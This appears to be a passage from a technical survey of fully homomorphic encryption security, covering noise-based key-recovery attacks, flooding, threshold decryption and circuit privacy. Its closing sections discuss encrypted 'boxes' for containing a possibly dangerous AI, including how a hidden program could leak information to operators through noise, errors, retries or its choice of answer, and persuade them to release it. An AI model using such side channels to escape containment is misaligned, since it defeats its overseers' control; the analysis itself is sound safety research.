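The key holder could also measure the noise in each result and add flooding in proportion. Yuriy Polyakov proposed a way to do this for CKKS, and PALISADE and later OpenFHE adopted his method. If the inputs are real numbers and the computation keeps them real, anything in the imaginary parts of the slots is noise. The decryption program calculates the standard deviation of this noise and uses it to set the amount of flooding. Adding many copies of one ciphertext increases the noise, so the flooding increases too.

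The amount of flooding now depends on the noise, which depends on the messages. Li and colleagues used PALISADE to compute x₁² − x₂, which is 0 for both (0, 0) and (100, 10,000). Over 100 runs with a single slot, the average error was about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ for the zero inputs and 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger ones, more than 100 times as large. An observer could therefore usually tell from a single result which inputs were used.

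Li and colleagues left open whether this method reveals more than the size of the inputs. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026) showed in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes* that it does. They recovered the complete secret key from OpenFHE's version within hours on an average laptop.

### Fewer wrong decryptions

After Cheon and colleagues published their attacks on exact schemes, designers began aiming for failure probabilities of 2⁻¹²⁸. The direct way to do this is to choose larger parameters, which slows the computation.

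Bernard, Joye and colleagues, in *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, found a more efficient way to lower the error probability in TFHE and related schemes. The server can calculate the rounding errors from modulus switching, so it can detect a risky ciphertext in advance and replace it with another encryption of the same message.

Suppose a binary key has four entries, and the rounding errors in the mask are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Each error counts only where the key has a 1, which happens half the time, so their expected total is 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.41. The server adds an encryption of 0 and rounds again, and the errors are now 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. This lowers the expected total to 0 and the standard deviation to about 0.27. The server uses the new ciphertext if the expected total plus a chosen number of standard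 deviations stays within a limit. For a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, that number is 13.11, assuming the total is approximately Gaussian. A stricter test allows for the worst possible key and does not need this assumption.

With this method, a parameter set designed for a failure probability of 2⁻⁶⁴ achieves 2⁻¹²⁸. Zama uses the method in version 1.0 of TFHE-rs and reports a slowdown of around 10 percent, whereas the usual approach would at least double the computation time.

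### Restricting what the server may compute

In *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues include a description of the application in key generation. The description lists the permitted circuits and the permitted inputs for each. An attacker in their version of the IND-CPA-D game can request only those computations.

In this model, an exact scheme that is correct for the application is IND-CPA-D secure if and only if it is semantically secure. For CKKS, flooding only has to cover the largest noise that a permitted computation can produce. The designer estimates the noise on representative inputs, chooses parameters, and repeats until the parameters meet the precision and security targets. Later, the client checks that its inputs are in the permitted range, and the server checks that the circuit is on the list of permitted circuits. The key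 holder can also refuse to release a result that is too noisy.

Alexandru and colleagues use this model to argue that Guo and colleagues misused OpenFHE. Adding k different inputs and adding one input k times are different circuits, even though they give the same answer when the inputs are equal, and OpenFHE is designed to be used with a separate noise estimate for each. Alexandru and colleagues make a similar argument about the attack on BFV by Cheon and colleagues, who chose their own parameters instead of letting OpenFHE generate them for the application. Stehlé, however, traced the success of that attack to an error in the library's noise bound.

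A client cares less about whether such an attack counts as misuse than about whether anyone would prevent it. The model assumes that all parties follow the protocol, even if they are curious. A dishonest server could skip its own check, and a library that performs no checks leaves checking entirely to its users. A client that doesn't trust the server needs some evidence that the server ran the agreed circuit, such as a cryptographic proof, which adds overhead.

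### Correctness when the attacker chooses

The usual definition of correctness considers one computation on properly encrypted inputs. In practice, an attacker may choose each new computation after seeing the results of earlier ones. *Reactive Correctness, sINDCPA-D-Security and Deterministic Evaluation for TFHE* (Smart and Walter, 2025) therefore studies reactive correctness, which requires every result to decrypt correctly even against such an attacker, except with negligible probability. A semantically secure scheme with this property is IND-CPA-D secure.

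Public-key encryption also lets the attacker choose the randomness in its own ciphertexts. The IND-CPA-D game does not cover this possibility, because its encryption oracle draws the randomness honestly. Bernard and colleagues point out that even a proof that a ciphertext is well formed does not show that its randomness came from the right distribution. In a simple additive scheme, an attacker can get 10,000 ciphertexts whose noise has the same sign in about 20,000 attempts. Their noises would sum to about 8,000 times the standard deviation of a single noise, compared with about 100 times for honest ciphertexts.

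They propose a stronger notion, sIND-CPA-D, in which the attacker can also choose the randomness used to encrypt its messages. To show that it is stronger, they modify a secure scheme so that it encrypts the wrong bit whenever part of the randomness is all zeros. This almost never happens in honest encryption, so the scheme remains IND-CPA-D secure, but an attacker who chooses the randomness can cause the error at will and break sIND-CPA-D security.

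As a remedy, the server can rerandomise every input by adding a fresh encryption of 0 before it evaluates a function. The attacker does not know which encryption the server used. Rerandomising also helps with repeated inputs in TFHE, because copies of one ciphertext then have different masks and rounding errors.

*Randomization in FHE and TFHE* (Smart and Walter, 2026) gives three conditions for sIND-CPA-D security at the 128-bit level. The scheme must have 128 bits of semantic security, each basic operation must fail with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸ on fresh inputs, and evaluation must be randomised.

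Randomised evaluation makes it harder to verify a server's work, because another server that repeats the computation gets a different ciphertext. For TFHE, Smart and Walter solve this by deriving the randomness from a hash of the function and all its inputs, so anyone can repeat the computation exactly. Their proof treats the hash function as perfectly random and requires each fresh ciphertext to come with a proof of correct encryption. It also assumes that a TFHE-specific version of HintLWE is hard and that noise after many chained operations looks like noise after a single operation on fresh inputs.

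### Why unlimited addition is never safe

Checri and colleagues proved in 2026 that a scheme cannot be IND-CPA-D secure if it can add encrypted messages by a linear operation on the ciphertexts. This result covers the basic forms of BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE if they allow additions without bootstrapping immediately afterwards.

The toy scheme modulo 97 shows why linear addition is so powerful. Suppose an attacker wants to read the ciphertext ((20, 31), 6), and also has three encryptions of 0:

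- ((3, 7), 95)
- ((7, 40), 86)
- ((1, 0), 6).

The attacker solves three linear equations to find that 12 times the first ciphertext plus 69 times the second plus 83 times the third equals ((20, 31), 6), then requests this sum. The referee in the IND-CPA-D game records the result as 0, because every input was 0, and decrypts it to 1, the message in the target ciphertext.

An attacker with enough known ciphertexts can usually build any other ciphertext in this way, including malformed ones that no honest client would produce. Checri and colleagues show that, for this class, any attack that relies on decrypting chosen ciphertexts can be turned into one that uses only honestly computed ciphertexts. Limiting an attacker to passive attacks therefore offers no protection.

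The proofs that exact schemes and flooded CKKS are IND-CPA-D secure assume that the noise stays within its bound for every permitted computation, so this does not contradict them. In the example, the noises of the three encryptions of 0 are 3, −1 and 1, so the noise of the sum is 12·3 − 69 + 83 = 50. This is above the limit of about 24, and the scheme does not evaluate the sum correctly. No choice of parameters could fix this for all sums, since the same ciphertext cannot decrypt to both 0 and 1.

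Both results therefore hold, but under different assumptions about which operations are permitted. The impossibility result assumes the attacker can request any sum without bootstrapping. Bernard and colleagues require a circuit to bootstrap whenever the noise would otherwise grow too large, and do not count attacks that break this rule. Alexandru and colleagues exclude such sums from the application.

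In the flooding construction of Li and colleagues, every ciphertext carries a public noise bound, which addition increases. If each fresh ciphertext has a bound of 3, the sum has a bound of (12 + 69 + 83)·3 = 492. Flooding of that size would hide everything modulo 97. The original ciphertext ((20, 31), 6) has a bound of 3, so the scheme treats it differently from the sum, even though both contain the same numbers.

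A method that measures the noise at decryption cannot make this distinction, because it uses only the ciphertext and the key. Checri and colleagues conclude that no natural scheme based on LWE or RLWE can become IND-CPA-D secure this way.

### When several parties decrypt together

In threshold decryption, each party applies its share of the secret key to the ciphertext and publishes a partial decryption. Anyone can combine the partial decryptions to obtain the result. Each one needs its own mask, even in an exact scheme, because the parties publish their partial decryptions before the final rounding.

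Suppose two parties hold the shares (2, 1) and (3, 10), which add up to the toy key (5, 11). For the ciphertext ((20, 31), 6), they compute 20·2 + 31·1 = 71 and 20·3 + 31·10 = 370, or 79 modulo 97. The sum is 53 modulo 97, and subtracting it from 6 gives the usual raw decryption, 50. But if the first party publishes 71, everyone learns an exact equation about its share, and a second decryption would usually reveal the whole share.

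The parties can instead add masks of 2 and −4 and publish 73 and 75. The raw decryption becomes 52, which still rounds to 1. Real masks have to be far larger than the noise they hide. Each mask must also be large enough to hide the noise on its own, because dishonest parties know their own masks and can subtract them. An exact scheme removes the masks by rounding at the end, but it needs a larger modulus to accommodate them. In CKKS, the masks remain in the result and reduce its precision.

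Bergamaschi and colleagues also mention lighter methods. One, by Micciancio and Suhl, needs less masking noise than the ciphertext already contains, but nobody knows whether it works for structured versions of LWE such as RLWE.

Masking does not stop the parties from decrypting the wrong ciphertext. In *HE-OFT*, a group of organisations trains a shared classifier that stays encrypted under a joint CKKS key. A dishonest server could present part of the encrypted classifier as the answer to a query, and the parties could not tell the difference. The paper proves that the server has to be honest whenever clients decrypt ciphertexts it presents.

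Even correct answers can reveal too much about the classifier. If the system returned numerical scores, a user could reconstruct a linear classifier with d features from d + 1 well-chosen queries. *HE-OFT* therefore returns only the predicted label and limits the number of queries.

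## What does the key holder learn beyond the output?

The key holder can compute the exact noise in any ciphertext, so an evaluated ciphertext may reveal both the result and how the server computed it. This matters if the server contributed its own secrets or if nobody trusts the program that produced the result.

In the integer scheme with r₁ = 3, r₂ = 5 and the key 1,001, the bit pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) all give products that decrypt to 0, but their noises are 30, 33 and 35. A key holder who knows r₁ and r₂ can therefore tell which pair was encrypted.

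The key holder may not even need r₂. Suppose the first bit belongs to the client and the second is the server's secret. The client encrypts 0 with r₁ = 3, so its ciphertext leaves a remainder of 6. The client should learn nothing about the server's bit from the product, because 0 times either bit is 0. But if the product leaves a remainder of 66, the client can divide by 6 to get 11, which is odd, so the server's bit was 1. A remainder of 60 would have given 10, and the bit would have been 0.

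### Reading a model from one answer

The same thing can happen to a company's model. Suppose an exact lattice scheme multiplies messages by 1,000, and a client encrypts the numbers 4 and 1 with noises of 2 and 3. The server multiplies the ciphertexts by its secret weights, 5 and 7, and adds the results. The raw decryption is 5·4,002 + 7·1,003 = 27,031, so the output is 27 and the noise is 31. The client knows its own inputs and noises, which gives two equations:

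4w₁ + w₂ = 27
2w₁ + 3w₂ = 31.

Their only solution is (5, 7), the complete model. If the weights are non-negative whole numbers, the output alone would have left seven possibilities.

On a forum for users of Zama's libraries, nmain asked in *Circuit Privacy* whether customers could learn a company's private model this way. The answer was that TFHE is not circuit private.

In this example, the client could also find the weights from the masks. The mask of the result is 5 times the first input mask plus 7 times the second, so anyone who has the input and result ciphertexts can solve for the weights without the key. The server can prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of zero, which gives the result a new random mask. Kluczniak explains in *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice* that a new mask is not enough, because the noise may still depend on the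 computation. If the encryption of zero has noise between −3 and 3, the total noise will be between 28 and 34. Without that added noise, the seven possible pairs of weights would produce noises of 21, 31, 41 and so on up to 81. Only 31 is within 3 of the total, so the client can still find the weights.

### Defining circuit privacy

Halevi defines circuit privacy with a simulator, an efficient algorithm that imitates what the client receives. The simulator gets the client's inputs and the function's output, but no description of the function. The scheme is circuit private if no efficient test can distinguish the simulated ciphertext from the real one, even given the randomness the client used to generate its keys and encrypt its data. The client then learns nothing from the ciphertext beyond the output, because it could have run the simulator itself.

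In the example, the simulator receives the inputs 4 and 1 and the output 27. These values fit both the weights (5, 7), which give the ciphertext a noise of 31, and the weights (6, 3), which give it a noise of 21. The simulator has no way to determine which noise to use, so the scheme is not circuit private.

Semantic security protects the client's data from people without the key, so it does not imply circuit privacy. A server could attach a short description of its function to every result without revealing anything about the client's data. *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles* (Döttling and Dujmovic, 2022) states that an ordinary scheme protects the server only through compactness, which limits how much information fits into a ciphertext. That limit can be high, since a TFHE ciphertext with 631 numbers of 32 bits has room for about 2,500 one-byte weights.

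Döttling and Dujmovic point out that circuit-private evaluation has to be randomised, because otherwise the client could test a guess about the function by repeating the evaluation.

Not every application needs this protection. Kluczniak gives the example of a client that privately looks up an entry in a database that is not secret. For neural networks, he considers it essential to keep the model confidential.

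### Flooding the result

The server can hide the existing noise by flooding the ciphertext before returning it, much as a client floods decrypted results to protect its key. The server cannot measure this noise, so it relies on a public bound.

Halevi's method replaces the mask with a random selection of the public key's encryptions of zero and adds a number drawn uniformly from −B to B. In the example, the possible noises differ by at most 60, so the statistical distance between any two flooded results is at most 60/(2B + 1). With B = 400, the total noise stays below the rounding limit of 500, and the distance is at most about 7.5 percent. To reduce the distance to 2⁻⁴⁰, the server would have to choose from about 66 trillion values, and the scheme would have to multiply messages by at least that number instead of 1,000.

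Izabachene (2026), in *Contributions to Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, notes that BFV, BGV and CKKS can accommodate flooding because their moduli are already large. Schemes like TFHE use much smaller moduli. Kluczniak puts their usual size at 32 to 54 bits and estimates that flooding would require more than 110 bits, and a larger dimension to preserve security.

In CKKS, flooding also reduces precision. Kluczniak and Santato prove in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that Gaussian noise can make CKKS circuit private if the size of the noise is exponential in the security parameter. They also show that this requirement is tight, because with noise that grows more slowly, an efficient attacker can distinguish two computations that should give the same answer.

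Some designers hoped to avoid this overhead by having the server encrypt the function under its own key, evaluate it on the client's encrypted data, and remove its layer of encryption before returning the result. Kluczniak and Santato call it a myth that this alone gives circuit privacy. The server's partial decryption still needs as much flooding as an ordinary result.

Costache, Nürnberger and Silde (2023) argue that BGV is circuit private without flooding if the client behaves honestly and has limited computing power. Under Halevi's definition, this cannot hold for a deterministic evaluation, because the client could repeat it. The result must therefore depend on some randomness in the evaluation or on a definition that gives the client less information.

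### Washing a ciphertext

Sanitising removes everything from a ciphertext except its message. Any two ciphertexts with the same message should have nearly the same distribution after sanitising, even given the secret key. If the server sanitises every result before returning it, the scheme is circuit-private, whatever function the server evaluated.

In 2016, Léo Ducas and Damien Stehlé proposed doing this by bootstrapping repeatedly and adding a moderate amount of random noise each time. The random noise is needed because the noise after bootstrapping still depends on the old ciphertext. Bootstrapping again lowers the noise so that more can be added.

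Each round removes part of the remaining difference between ciphertexts of the same message. Suppose one round brings any two such ciphertexts within statistical distance δ of each other. Their distributions then match except for a fraction δ of the probability. The next round keeps the matching part matched and leaves at most a fraction δ of the rest unmatched, so the distance is at most δ². After k rounds, it is at most δᵏ.

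In the example, B = 60 gives a distance of at most 60/121, just under ½, and the total noise stays far below 500. If every round achieved this distance, 80 rounds would bring it below 2⁻⁸⁰. If each round achieved 1/256, ten would be enough. Halevi shows that this method works with a modulus that grows only polynomially with the security parameter, whereas a single flooding step needs a modulus that grows faster than any polynomial.

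Ducas and Stehlé suggested 8 to 16 rounds for FHEW, but warned that the estimate was rough. Kluczniak later found that their proposed parameters do not provide circuit privacy, because bootstrapping with them produces errors too often. An error changes the message, so two ciphertexts that started with the same message may end with different ones. He also found that this method cannot give more than 30 bits of statistical security with polynomials of 1,024 coefficients or fewer, which many fast versions of bootstrapping use.

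### Randomising the computation itself

A server can also randomise the computation so that the key holder cannot reliably reconstruct it from the noise. In 2016, Bourse, del Pino, Minelli and Wee showed how to do this for GSW in *FHE Circuit Privacy Almost for Free*.

GSW multiplication normally splits each number into binary digits, which multiply the errors in the other ciphertext. With binary digits, 6 can only be written as 0·1 + 1·2 + 1·4. If the digits can be other small integers, 6 can be written in many more ways, such as 2·1 + 0·2 + 1·4 and 0·1 − 1·2 + 2·4. With errors of 3, −1 and 2, these three versions add noise of 1, 8 and 5, respectively.

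When the server splits a number into digits, Bourse and colleagues choose the digits at random from a Gaussian distribution, and they add a little extra noise after each multiplication. They prove that the total noise is then almost independent of that number. The method needs neither flooding nor bootstrapping, but it covers only circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. Their results are asymptotic, and Kluczniak notes that they gave no concrete parameters or implementation.

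Kluczniak adapted the idea to TFHE and FHEW in 2024. The server randomises the multiplications inside a single bootstrapping and adds a fresh encryption of zero at the end to replace the mask. At 80 bits of statistical security, sanitising a ciphertext took 0.9 to 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 seconds for ordinary bootstrapping. Ducas and Stehlé's method, with parameters that Kluczniak corrected, was 1.56 to 7.88 times slower than his. Drawing Gaussian random numbers accounted for 40 to 78 percent of his running time, so a faster generator would shorten it considerably.

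The server needs to sanitise only the ciphertexts it returns. A computation with 10,000 ordinary bootstrappings of 0.14 seconds each would take about 23 minutes on one processor thread, and sanitising one result would add about a second.

Izabachene and Florian Bourse published another version for TFHE in 2022. It protects the function only from clients with limited computing power, but it needs much less public key material. The server adds one ring encryption of zero at the end, while Kluczniak's method requires roughly 2,900 to 5,000 ordinary encryptions of zero in the public key. Izabachene reports an overhead of about 25 percent over ordinary bootstrapping with the same parameters. That figure assumes the server has drawn its Gaussian numbers in advance, so it excludes the step that may take the most computation. The method also cannot use the parameters that make ordinary bootstrapping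 fastest, and Izabachene acknowledges that Kluczniak's implementation is faster.

In *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* (Hwang, 2025), the server randomises the ciphertext once before and once after an unmodified TFHE bootstrapping. Izabachene describes this as a significant improvement on her own method, with better timings. Hwang's method builds on her way of randomising ciphertexts but avoids the random digits.

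### Clients that cheat

These methods assume that the client generated its keys and ciphertexts correctly. A dishonest client could give its ciphertexts far more noise than the server's bound allows, and the server's flooding would then be too small to hide how the computation changed that noise. The client can read the server's secrets from the raw decryption even if the answer is wrong.

One solution is to make the client prove that it followed the rules. Hwang and co-authors designed such a proof for TFHE public keys. Ducas and Stehlé had warned that this would be difficult because the keys can be several gigabytes.

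Döttling and Dujmovic avoid the need for a proof by using a ciphertext that is too short to carry both of two secrets. Suppose the client should receive one of two answers, depending on its encrypted bit. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It picks two long random strings and uses the client's bit to select one of them under encryption.
2. It compresses the result into a ciphertext shorter than the two strings together. However the client constructed its key and its input, this ciphertext cannot contain all the information in both strings.
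3. It masks each answer with a value derived from one of the strings, so at least one answer remains hidden.
4. It removes the mask from the selected answer under encryption and returns the result.

An honest client gets the answer it asked for, and even a dishonest one cannot learn both. Döttling and Dujmovic extend this to all functions by using garbled circuits, which evaluate a function without revealing its intermediate values. The returned ciphertext can also be used as an input to another protected computation, which is useful when several organisations work on one encrypted database and some may be colluding with its owner.

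### Reading the output of an untrusted program

The operators of a cryptographic box may hold the key to everything inside it, but they want only a small, agreed output. Neither Christiano's proposal nor Terrisse's discusses noise, but the definition of circuit privacy implies that even if the output is limited to k bits, the operators can learn more than k bits if they also see raw decryptions, noise or failures.

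If a simulator can produce everything the key holder sees from the k output bits, the key holder can learn at most k bits about the hidden program, apart from a negligible error. An unsanitised ciphertext gives no such guarantee. In GSW, for example, the position of the first 0 in a product of eight encrypted bits affects the noise, so a key holder who measures the noise could learn up to three bits beyond the output. The program has no access to the random errors in the ciphertexts, so it could not control the noise precisely, but it could still make some values more likely than others.

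The operators would therefore have to sanitise the result while it is still encrypted, and round it before any person, log file or other program sees it. Rounding alone would hide the noise from people, but the machine with the key would still process the noise, which might affect the machine's power use or radiation. A sanitised ciphertext's distribution depends only on the keys and the output bits, so the hidden program can influence the machine with the key only through those bits.

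Sanitising cannot repair a wrong result. With a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ per gate, a run of 2⁵⁰ gates would contain about a thousand errors, and one of them could turn a failed safety test into a pass. At 2⁻¹²⁸ per gate, the chance of any error in the run would be at most 2⁻⁷⁸, provided the program cannot choose values that make failures more likely.

Error messages and repeated attempts also count as output. Operators who can see "pass", "fail" or "invalid result" receive up to 1.6 bits instead of one. If they rerun the program up to 100 times until it produces a valid result, the number of attempts could convey another 6.6 bits.

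Christiano's design releases the second program's message as well as the bit that shows whether it passed, so safety depends on the test rather than on limiting the output to a few bits. If a problem has only one correct answer, the hidden program can decide only whether to provide it, but if there are several, it can influence the operators by choosing among them, as Christiano acknowledges. A choice among 1,024 valid answers would convey ten bits.

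Terrisse thinks even short messages would be dangerous. When a reader suggested that 2¹⁶ bits might be too few for a superintelligence to persuade people to release it, Terrisse replied that this is 8,192 characters of ordinary text, "way more than enough". Terrisse would expect even 256 bits, or 32 characters, to be too many if people examined the output closely. Terrisse would not approve of building a superintelligence even if nothing were decrypted.

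A limit of 256 bits would also do little to restrict what the operators learn if they kept the raw decryptions. With 32-bit TFHE values and one output bit per ciphertext, they could read up to 8,192 bits, the equivalent of 1,024 characters.
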